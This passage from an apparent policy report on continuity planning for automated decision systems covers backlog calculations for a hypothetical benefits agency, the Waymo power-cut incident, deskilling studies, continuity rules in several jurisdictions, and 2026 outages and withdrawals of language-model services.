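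The software can process 3,000 claims a day, which is 1,000 more than arrive, so the backlog looks like five days' work. But the software flags 12.4% of claims, and officers can review only 300 a day. The number of claims the agency can finish is therefore

300 / 0.124 ≈ 2,420 a day.

That is 420 more than arrive, and 5,100 / 420 ≈ 12 working days.

Counting reviews gives the same answer. The backlog contains about 632 claims that the software will flag, and officers have 52 spare reviews a day after they finish the new flags. If the weekly audit continues, it will use 40 of those 52, and the backlog will take 53 working days to clear. The agency shouldn't just cancel the audit, because recently repaired software needs more checking than usual. Three officers borrowed from another team could cover the audit by doing 15 reviews a day each.

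Most of the waiting is avoidable even without extra staff. If the agency slows the software to the officers' pace, claims that need no review wait behind claims that do. It should run the software at full speed and let only the flagged claims queue. The software then catches up in about five days and leaves roughly 370 flagged claims, which take officers another seven. The table measures waiting in claim-days (one claim waiting for one day) and assumes that other staff cover the audit:

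| Plan | Working days to clear the backlog | Claim-days of waiting after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Software slowed to the officers' pace | 12 | 31,000 |
| Software at full speed | 12 | 15,000 |
| Full speed and two extra officers | 8 | 14,000 |
| Full speed and five extra officers | 5 | 13,000 |

Adding more than five officers would not help, because the software would then be the limit. The agency could also clear the backlog in five days by skipping review of the 72 least risky flags each day. If those claims had an 8% chance of error, about 29 more wrong outputs would take effect, costing 5,900 units, while the shorter wait would save about 9,000. That net gain is too small to justify releasing outputs the agency has good reason to doubt, so extra officers are the better choice if it can get them.

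Triage changes who waits but not the total waiting time. If the software takes the oldest claims first, it gets through the 5,100 in less than two days, and new claimants wait up to two days. If it takes new claims first, the people caught in the outage can wait five more days after the three they have already lost. Taking the oldest first spreads the waiting more fairly. People with no other money should go ahead of everyone. If there are 500 of them, the software can process their claims in about an hour and a half, provided the form asks about other income so that staff can find them.

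The three-day limit in Section 6 on a full stop for a doubled error rate leaves out the time needed to catch up afterward. After a three-day stop, the catch-up adds 15,000 claim-days of waiting, or about 61,000 units of harm, to the 40,800 from the stop itself, while the stop prevents only 48,000. Including the catch-up, a one-day stop causes about 13,600 units of harm and prevents 16,000. The limit is therefore one day, unless the agency pays people provisionally while they wait, which removes much of the harm.

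### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo had a similar shortage of staff for its driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

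Other reports support this explanation but describe worse effects. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had started the power cut. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. Its own account omits the ambulance and the fires. It also omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, so outsiders can't work out how many more staff Waymo would have needed.

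Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car could have been working as designed while the service as a whole failed. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Remote staff who help one car at a time may struggle with this, since they may need to move one car before they can free the next.

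Organizations usually staff human support for requests that arrive independently. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each answer takes two minutes. Three or four people can handle that. If a power cut makes every car request help five times an hour, the company needs about 167 people. An agency has the same problem when one employer's new payslip makes hundreds of claims look doubtful on the same morning. It should have enough staff for the largest surge it can foresee from a single cause, or reduce the number of requests.

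Waymo chose to reduce its cars' requests to staff by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This gives staff less work but also removes some human checks in unusual conditions, so the company needs evidence that the cars were right in most of the cases they asked about. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the incident showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

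### Can people always take over?

Organisations often defend automation by saying that staff can take over if it fails. That requires enough staff who have the right information and still know how to do the work. NERL and Waymo were short of staff. Lost skills are harder to notice, because nobody tests them until the system fails.

The classic argument is in Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms. It can be put in steps:

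1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable.
2. They can't automate everything, so the operator keeps whatever is left, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault.
4. People lose skills that they don't use.
5. So automation weakens the skills on which its own fallback depends.

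Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while beginners kept overshooting. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. According to a passage quoted on the flying website Inner Airmanship (2018), the operator can also end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought about how to support.

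The argument is strongest for work that staff have stopped doing entirely. The example agency's officers still review 248 flagged claims a day, so they see plenty of difficult ones, but the software extracts the figures for them. If deciding a claim without that help takes 50% longer, they can decide only 200 a day, and 5,400 claims are waiting after three days instead of 5,100. That difference is small, and a loss of accuracy would matter more. If officers out of practice got 6% of claims wrong instead of 1%, the manual fallback would be less accurate than the software, which gets 4% wrong on an ordinary day.

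### What the studies of endoscopists found

The best-known recent evidence comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

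The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Before their centres introduced the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The detection rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

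Venet Osmani offered other possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. According to the paper, the number of examinations rose because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists.

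The detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. The difference could be chance. But if lost skill were the only cause, the AI's help should have made up for at least some of it, and perhaps all. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. In their reply to published letters, the researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

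A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

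| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, though, the uncertainty allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also measured a different situation, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using the AI.

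The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback, because an outage interrupts people who were using the system until it failed. Even a temporary loss of skill would affect the first days of an outage, and the outage may not last longer than that. However, the evidence is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies of medical staff losing skill after using AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish one. Reading a payslip is also a different skill from spotting a growth on a moving image. An agency can't rule out a loss of ability among its officers, but it can't assume the loss will be a fifth.

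### Keeping the skill alive

The usual recommendation is that staff regularly work without the system. In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "AI-off" practice, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how well staff perform with and without AI. They argue that people can reasonably move their attention to other tasks when a tool does one reliably, as long as the organisation preserves the skills it will need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

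None of these studies tested whether such practice works, and the Polish figures give some reason for doubt. The doctors there did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without AI in the second period, so if they lost skill, they lost it while working without AI nearly half the time. Practice alone may therefore not be enough, and the audit is at least as important because it shows whether the practice is working.

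The example agency already has most of what it needs. The weekly audit gives each of the 20 officers ten claims to decide from scratch. The agency should rotate this work through the whole team instead of giving it to two or three specialists. A second officer settles the disagreements, so the agency can count the officers' mistakes as well as the software's. At a 1% error rate, it would expect about eight mistakes in a month of 800 claims, and 20 mistakes would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

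The agency also needs a drill, because the audit doesn't prepare officers to work without the screens and tools that go down with the software. Once a quarter, officers could decide 50 real claims using only the documents and tools they would have in an outage. The software would flag about 242 of the other 1,950 claims, so officers would have about 292 to decide that day, which fits within the plan's figure of 300 if the audit moves to another day. The agency should time the work and have a second officer check the decisions before they take effect. If officers take twice as long as expected, the figure of 300 is too high, and the agency can correct it before an outage.

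Drills should also include the people outside the team whom staff would need to call. The UK review recommended that airlines, airports and air traffic controllers regularly rehearse major failures together. It noted that the report on the 2014 outage had already described a lack of joint planning. At NERL, a rehearsal in which engineers had to contact the manufacturer might have exposed the four-hour delay in its procedure.

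## What a business-continuity plan must contain

A business-continuity plan sets out in advance which services an organisation will keep running in a crisis, at what level, and who will do the work. Most plans follow the method in ISO 22301, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. The standard is voluntary, but some customers insist that an outside auditor certify the organisation's compliance.

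### The standard method

The method has six steps:

1. List the services and estimate how the harm grows the longer each one is interrupted. The standard calls this a business impact analysis.
2. Set each service's **maximum tolerable disruption**, the longest interruption before the harm becomes unacceptable.
3. Set a shorter **recovery time objective**, the time within which the organisation plans to have the service working again, and a minimum level of service that counts as working.
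4. Identify what each service depends on, and what could interrupt it.
5. Choose the arrangements that meet those targets and write the procedures.
6. Exercise the plan, and revise it when something changes.

In its first step, the example agency uses the costs from earlier sections. The last column below shows the fallback from Section 7, in which the agency pays renewals provisionally and assigns its officers to first-time claims.

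| Length of outage | Nobody acts | Officers decide 300 claims a day | Officers take first-time claims and the agency pays renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8,000 | 6,800 | 7,400 |
| 3 days | 48,000 | 40,800 | 26,600 |
| 5 days | 120,000 | 102,000 | 51,600 |
| 10 days | 440,000 | 374,000 | 139,100 |

These totals rise smoothly, so they don't reveal the point at which the harm becomes unacceptable. Somebody has to choose it. As with the price of a wrong refusal in Section 2, the senior official should first ask people who represent claimants. Suppose they say that most claimants can manage for two weeks, but that those with no other money can't manage for more than two days. About one claimant in ten is in that position. The agency could then set these targets, in working days:

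| Service | Claims a day | Maximum tolerable disruption | Recovery time objective | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 1,200 | 2 days | 1 day | Last month's amount, paid provisionally |
| First-time claims, no other money | 80 | 2 days | 1 day | Officers decide all of them |
| Other first-time claims | 720 | 10 days | 4 days | Officers decide 220 a day |

The first two rows set targets for restoring the service within a day, even if the software is still down. Only the last row sets a deadline for restoring the software.

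That deadline is four days instead of ten because of the backlog. Each day of the outage adds 500 first-time claims to the queue, and the software will flag about 62 of them once it returns. Officers have 52 spare reviews a day, provided other staff cover the audit, so the backlog from each day of outage takes about 1.2 days to clear. A claimant could wait through both the outage and the clearing of the backlog, which together last about 2.2 days for each day of outage. The longest wait would therefore be just under nine days for a four-day outage and eleven days for a five-day outage.

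### When the system runs but nobody can trust it

ISO 22301 defines a disruption as an "unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery of products and services". By that definition, a thousand wrong refusals count as a disruption, just as an outage does. But the targets above are measured from the start of the interruption, and in a silent failure nobody knows when that was.

For silent failures, the plan needs a target for the time to detect the fault as well as the time to recover from it. If the error rate doubles, the weekly audit in Section 3 takes an average of 2.3 weeks, or about 11.5 working days, to raise the alarm. By then, someone whom the software wrongly refused on the first day has already passed the ten-day limit, and extra officers and spare servers can't help them. Auditing 400 outputs a week instead of 200 cuts the average to 6.5 days, which leaves 3.5 days to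 find the claimant and correct the decision.

Backups also need different treatment after a silent failure, because last night's copy will contain wrong refusals too. IT departments normally set a "recovery point objective", the amount of recent data the organisation can accept losing, and make copies often enough to meet it. After a silent failure, the useful restore point is the last date on which the agency had good evidence that its outputs were right. The plan has to say how staff will list the outputs issued since then. If the alarm takes 2.3 weeks, there will be about 23,000 of them, of which about 920 more than usual will be wrong.

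That list depends on records made before the failure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 7*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, covers version control, which lets staff identify which version of a system made a decision and restore earlier ones. The statement applies to training data and models as well as code, and to tools that an agency buys.

### Showing that the repaired system is right

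After an outage, engineers can see that the system is back, because outputs start to arrive. After a silent failure the outputs never stopped, so their arrival is no evidence of anything. The plan should define recovery as passing a test, and the example agency needs three:

- **Old claims.** The software decides the 2,000 claims from the last ten weekly audits again. Officers have already settled the right answers, so this costs almost no staff time, and it shows whether the repair has broken something else.
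- **Claims of the kind that failed.** The software has to get 50 of these right in a row, the same check that Section 2 applied to an untested type of claim.
- **New claims chosen at random.** Officers decide them without seeing the output, and a limit on disagreements decides whether the system may return.

The third test should assume that the system is still faulty until the results show otherwise. The control chart in Section 3 assumes that the system is sound until it makes more errors than chance would explain, but that assumption is no longer justified for a system that has just failed. The limit should therefore be low enough that a system with an error rate still at 8% would rarely pass.

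| True error rate after the repair | Chance of passing: 200 claims, at most 9 errors | Chance of passing: 400 claims, at most 22 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | 72% | 94% |
| 6% (half repaired) | 24% | 39% |
| 8% (not repaired) | 4% | 4% |

The smaller test would fail a properly repaired system more than a quarter of the time, and every needless failure prolongs the queue, so the larger test is worth the effort. But a half-repaired system would still pass the larger test about two times in five, which is a reason to keep auditing 400 outputs a week for the first month after the restart.

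The 400 claims need not be extra work, because officers are already deciding claims by hand during the stop. The first-time claims they usually choose wouldn't represent the whole caseload, so on two of the four days the agency could have them decide 200 randomly chosen claims a day and use the other 100 decisions for people with no other money. This would add about 240 first-time claims to the queue and raise the longest wait from 8.8 days to about 9.3, which is still within the limit.

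Someone outside the team that made the repair should sign off on the result. The system can also restart in stages, issuing grants first and holding refusals for another week, much as Australia's employment department planned for its payment penalties.

### Canada's directive

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to establish "strategies, plans and/or measures" for IT and business continuity (section 6.3.8). Canada later considered removing continuity from these rules. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels, and its Appendix C lists the requirements for each. The appendix set no continuity requirement at Level I, the lowest, but at Level IV it required recovery strategies and continuity plans "should the automated decision system be unavailable".

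The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada. It covers systems that replace or assist judgement, whether they use AI or simple rules. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, or to systems from before April 2020 that haven't changed significantly since.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire a department fills in to find its level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a score of 25% or less means Level I. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80% of those points, the risk score falls by 15%. A system with 48 risk points scores 28%, which is Level II, but the reduction brings it down to 24% and Level I. The questions that earn the reduction cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness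 and privacy, so a department can reach Level I, which has no continuity duty, without having thought about continuity.

A deeper problem with using this score is that it mostly measures the harm a decision can do, while a continuity plan is about the harm done when no decision comes. Software that only sorts claims into queues for officers might score low yet leave thousands of people waiting if it fails. A published Government of Canada assessment, apparently for a machine-learning system that handles Employment Insurance workload, lists "None" under continuity management.

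In late 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting section 6.3.8 because the government's general security policy already covers continuity. The draft wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) omitted the section and added a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems.

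The deletion would do little harm in an outage if departments actually apply the general policy. But that policy is unlikely to help with wrong outputs, because an IT continuity plan assumes that a running system is working correctly. The new duty on complaints and overrides is aimed at wrong outputs, but it provides no fallback while staff investigate.

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The numbering suggests that the continuity clause may still be in it. In the 2023 text, the clause sat between the duty to analyse effects on different groups and the duty to consult lawyers, which came four places later. The gap was three places in the draft that omitted the clause, and it is four again in the assessment tool's references to the amended directive, dated October 2025. A different new clause could also explain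 the wider gap. Section 6.3.8 is no longer the right citation for continuity, because that number now belongs to the analysis of effects on different groups.

### Australia

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 33* says agencies must create business continuity plans for their AI systems. Its Criterion 113 requires plans "to ensure critical systems remain operational during disruptions". This includes managing risks to the system's operation and planning for disaster recovery, backup and monitoring. Agencies must test the continuity plans "for relevance" and regularly review their success criteria and failure indicators.

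A system that wrongly refuses 160 people a day is still operational, so the phrase "remain operational" covers outages but not silent failures. An agency could still meet the criterion and cover silent failures by choosing its audited error rate as a failure indicator. Testing for relevance is also a weak requirement, since a plan can be relevant to the agency's work and fail the first time anyone uses it.

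The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives better advice on wrong outputs, though its guide is not binding. It wants a trained officer to be able to make the decision by hand and explain it to the applicant. Requiring an explanation is a useful test of a fallback, because an officer who can explain a refusal must understand the rule. The Ombudsman also says that agencies need a "pre-determined plan" for correcting errors where a decision could seriously harm people, and a way to assess how many people an error has affected (Section 10 covers both). Agencies still need to do all of this when they hire an outside supplier.

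### The European Union and the United States

The continuity provision in the EU's AI Act applies to providers. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans are an optional way to achieve this. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover benefit eligibility, creditworthiness, and pricing for life and health insurance, so a benefits agency and a bank's lending department would both be using systems of the kind the article covers.

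The date has moved to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament voted on the change on 16 June 2026, in a resolution whose French version is titled *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

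Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that may be creating a risk. This duty addresses wrong outputs but does not specify who decides the claims once the system is suspended.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards, and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system for that purpose unless it has a waiver. The memorandum doesn't call for a continuity plan, and the contingency plans that federal information-security rules require for computer systems mainly cover outages.

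### Finance

Financial firms in the EU have the most detailed duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many others since January 2025. They must analyse the impact of disruptions, set recovery time and recovery point objectives, and maintain continuity plans. All but the smallest firms must test their plans for systems that support critical functions at least yearly and after any substantive change to those systems.

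DORA also partly requires firms to prove that they have recovered. After an incident, a firm must run checks, including reconciliations, to make sure its data are intact. However, DORA's definition of an incident requires an event that compromises the security of computer systems. If a lending model refuses good customers because the economy has changed, the data are intact and security has not been compromised, so DORA's recovery duties probably don't apply.

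The Basel rules for trading models, described in Section 3, cover the case that DORA misses, because they are triggered by how often the model was wrong. A bank can count these errors because it learns its trading loss the next day, whereas a benefits agency has to pay officers to audit whether its refusals were right, which takes longer.

### Which rules cover wrong outputs

| Rule | Trigger | Outage | Wrong output | Testing |
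|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, 2023 text | System unavailable | Continuity plan at Level IV, none at Level I | Scheduled monitoring, no fallback | None required for the plan |
| Australia's Statement 33 | "Disruptions", undefined | Recovery and backup plans | Only if the agency's failure indicators include errors | Plans tested "for relevance" |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide (not binding) | System fails or staff can't update it immediately | Trained officers decide | Interim workarounds and a plan to correct errors | Continuing checks on decisions |
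| EU AI Act | Errors or faults (provider), a suspected risk (deployer) | Backup plans optional | Deployer suspends use, no fallback | Tests of the system, not of a fallback |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact use | Fail-safe where practicable | Monitoring, and an end to use that breaks the minimum practices | Tests of the system, not of a fallback |
| DORA | Security incident that harms data or services | Full plans with time limits | Checks on data, but not on a poor model with good data | Yearly and after substantive changes |
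| Basel trading-model rules | Too many exceptions | A missing figure counts as an exception | Standardised method replaces the model | Daily comparison with real losses |

Canada's 2023 clause is the only one explicitly limited to a system being unavailable. The others mention errors somewhere, but among the binding texts only the trading rules link a measured error rate to a named replacement. A benefits agency could comply with its own country's rules and still not have established who decides 2,000 claims when the software is running but making wrong decisions.

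Outages and unreliable decisions both draw on the same capacity of 300 decisions a day and the same powers to pay provisionally, so separate plans would commit the same officers twice. One argument for limiting the plan to outages is that "unavailable" is a clear trigger that an auditor can check, while "unreliable" invites disputes about statistics. Quality control also usually belongs to a different team. But the agency can make "unreliable" nearly as clear by writing the limits of 17 and 20 errors into the plan.

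### An outline of the plan

The plan itself can be short, since a person on duty at 17:30 has to use it. The example agency's could have these parts:

| Part | What it says | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Services and limits | The table of targets above, with the senior official's signature | Staff can see what to save first |
| 2. Triggers | No outputs for 30 minutes; 17 or 20 errors in 200; a change in the law; an unlawful decision | A running system can also start the plan |
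| 3. People | The holder of the power to stop on each shift, two deputies, and the supplier's emergency number | UK air traffic control took four hours to call its manufacturer |
| 4. First hour | Which outputs to hold, and the one-page table of faults and stops | Nobody has to look for the cause first |
| 5. Fallback | Renewals paid, officers on first-time claims, the legal power for each, and the work that officers drop | Staff would otherwise choose privately what to neglect |
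| 6. Suspect decisions | How to list every output of the affected kind since the last good audit, by software version | The correction team starts from this list |
| 7. Messages | Draft letters to claimants, and notices for staff, advice centres, the regulator and the tribunal | Australian job seekers still got warnings about penalties that had stopped |
| 8. Return | The three tests, the limit of 22 errors in 400, and who signs | The system is back when it passes |
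| 9. Other plans | Where to find the plans for losing a supplier and for correcting mass errors | Sections 9 and 10 cover these |
| 10. Upkeep | The date of the last exercise, its unfinished repairs, and who owns each one | Phone numbers and laws change |

Staff need a copy of the plan they can open when the network is down, on paper if necessary. Part 5 will go out of date fastest, because it assumes that officers can make 300 decisions a day. If staff cuts reduce that to 240, the minimum level for other first-time claims falls from 220 to 160 a day, and the queue grows by 560 a day. The queue would never clear after the restart, because the software normally flags 248 claims a day, more than officers could decide. The agency should therefore redo the calculation when it cuts staff, as it does when the software changes.

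### An exercise for a silent failure

The hardest parts of handling a silent failure are noticing it and not restarting the system too early. A typical continuity exercise, which begins with someone announcing that the system is down, tests neither. The agency can practise them on a copy of its software that can't send real letters or payments. The organisers fill the copy with invented claims in which one employer's monthly pay appears as weekly pay, and keep their own list of every decision the fault affects.

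| Time | What the participants learn | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The audit has found 17 errors in 200. Every screen shows the system working normally | Look for a common cause, and find that nine of the errors involve one employer |
| 10:00 | The system owner isn't answering her phone | Her deputy orders the stop without waiting for permission |
| 11:30 | The minister's office asks whether the stop can wait until Monday | Keep the stop, and log the request |
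| 13:00 | The supplier says it has fixed the fault, and all its monitoring lights are green | Keep the outputs on hold and begin the 400-claim test |
| 15:00 | The test finds 27 errors | Refuse the restart and continue the fallback |
| 18:00 | The sending program runs | Check that no held letter has left |

The organisers prepare the 400 answers beforehand, since officers couldn't decide that many claims in two hours. They should also ask staff for the list of suspect decisions by the end of the day and compare it with their own. If the fault affected 312 invented claimants and the staff list contains only 290 of them, the search would have missed 22 people in a real failure, and the organisers can trace why.

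This exercise starts when the audit raises the alarm, so it can't show whether the audit would have raised one. To test that, the agency can slip nine invented claims with wrong outputs into an ordinary week's 200 and count how many the officers mark as errors. The auditors shouldn't know which week it is. Somebody outside the audit team has to remove the invented claims from the count afterwards, or the test could set off the alarm.

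The agency could run the full exercise once a year and after any substantive change to the software, the schedule that DORA sets for financial firms. The organisers should change the fault each time, because staff who have practised with a misread payslip will look for that error again. Next year's fault might be an income limit that nobody updated, which auditors can also miss.

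## When a supplier's model is unavailable or withdrawn

The continuity plan in Section 8 assumes that the agency can repair its own system, but it can't repair a model that another company runs. Suppose the example agency's software sends each claim over the internet to a supplier's language model, which returns a decision and an estimated chance of error. The agency controls its instructions to the model, the case threshold, the records and the letters, but it has no copy of the model to restore from a backup. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC points out that customers can keep copies of their prompts and outputs but can't generate new outputs while the service is down.

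The supplier also depends on other companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to rent all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's condition that SpaceX may take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Anthropic's customers have no say in how Musk interprets this condition.

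### Four ways to lose a model

| Event | What happens | Warning | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Requests fail for minutes or hours | None | Wait, or use the fallback |
| Changed version | The supplier alters the model behind the same name | Sometimes | Hold outputs until the new version passes a test |
| Retirement | The supplier switches the model off on an announced date | Weeks or months | Test a replacement before that date |
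| Sudden withdrawal | The supplier or a government ends access at once | None | Switch to a model it has already tested |

A changed version is the hardest to notice because it can cause a silent failure, so an untested change to the model is a trigger on its own (Section 3).

An outage can also be partial. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June in which about 10% of requests to several models failed. The agency's plan starts after 30 minutes without any outputs, so this incident wouldn't have triggered it. If failures were independent, retrying each failed claim up to twice would leave about two of the day's 2,000 claims without an output. But failures often come in bursts, so the software should also count the claims that still have no output after the retries.

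### The outages of June and September 2026

On 2 June, Claude had problems for almost six hours. Anthropic (2026) posted its first notice at 06:04 UTC, had a fix in place by 10:42 and closed the incident at 11:49. The errors affected the website, the developer console and the API (the interface that customers' software uses), but IsDown's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026), which reproduces the incident report, names only one model. Customers whose software could switch to another Claude model may have been able to carry on.

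OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an outage about 17 hours after Claude's ended. OpenAI (2026) blamed a configuration change that overloaded infrastructure shared by several services. Its systems also wrongly rejected requests to Codex, its coding tool, with the error code for "too many requests". Software that responds to that code by waiting and retrying might never switch to a backup. The agency's switching rule should therefore depend on whether outputs arrive, not on the error message.

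On 3 September, three suppliers had problems at the same time:

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | None in public |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

The times for Claude come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of the outage at Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (also called xAI). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists OpenAI's incident as closed at 16:55, but the company told WIRED that it had a solution in place by 15:17.

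Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic rents computers in the same city, and its first outage notice came within minutes of Grok's. A shared data centre is the likeliest explanation for the Claude and Grok failures, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. OpenAI's failure seems to have had a separate cause. Its notice listed ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so software that switched from Claude to OpenAI that day may have kept working.

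### Does a second supplier solve the problem?

Yu recommends having several models and a way to switch between them. The usual argument is that two suppliers will rarely fail together. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the 90 days to 26 August, so it is reasonable to assume that each supplier is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, but warned that this averages across all models and customers. If the failures are independent, both suppliers are down for

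0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 13 minutes a year.

A single two-hour outage at both suppliers uses up nine years of that allowance. If a shared cause produced such an overlap once a year, both suppliers would be down at the same time for more than two hours a year, ten times the estimate. This requires only about 5% of each supplier's downtime to coincide.

A single overlap doesn't prove that failures are linked, however. If each supplier's 44 hours came as 15 outages of about three hours, the outages of two independent suppliers would overlap about once in seven years. The start times are stronger evidence. Outages of Claude and Grok began within five minutes of each other on 3 September, which on the same assumption would happen less than once in 200 years if the two suppliers were independent.

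Suppliers can fail together if they rent computers from the same company or rely on the same cloud or login service. Customers who leave a failed supplier may also overload the next one, and the same law or government order can apply to all of them. The agency should ask both suppliers where their models run before it treats them as independent.

Even if both suppliers are down at the same time for two hours every year, having a second supplier removes about 95% of the downtime. Whether that matters depends on the service. A hospital that ranks emergency patients may not be able to wait two hours. At the example agency, a three-hour outage from 9:00 would delay 750 claims, but the software could catch up by 17:20, before the letters go out at 18:00. Some flagged claims would wait until the next day. The agency hardly needs a second supplier for outages of this length, but it does need one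 in case its supplier withdraws the model.

### Models withdrawn in 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers got no notice. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

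The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model deployments. Anthropic was defending itself, but its objection also points to a risk that one legal rule could remove an agency's first and second suppliers at the same time.

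The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests getting the same model from a different host, which avoids testing a different model. This may help when one host's computers fail. It didn't help in June, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's older models stayed available and were probably the quickest replacement.

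The suspension covered 12 weekdays. If the example agency had relied on Fable 5 without a replacement and had used the fallback from Section 7, it would have had 6,000 first-time claims waiting when the suspension ended. By the calculation in Section 8, clearing them would have taken about 14 more working days, and the longest wait would have been about 26 days, compared with a limit of ten.

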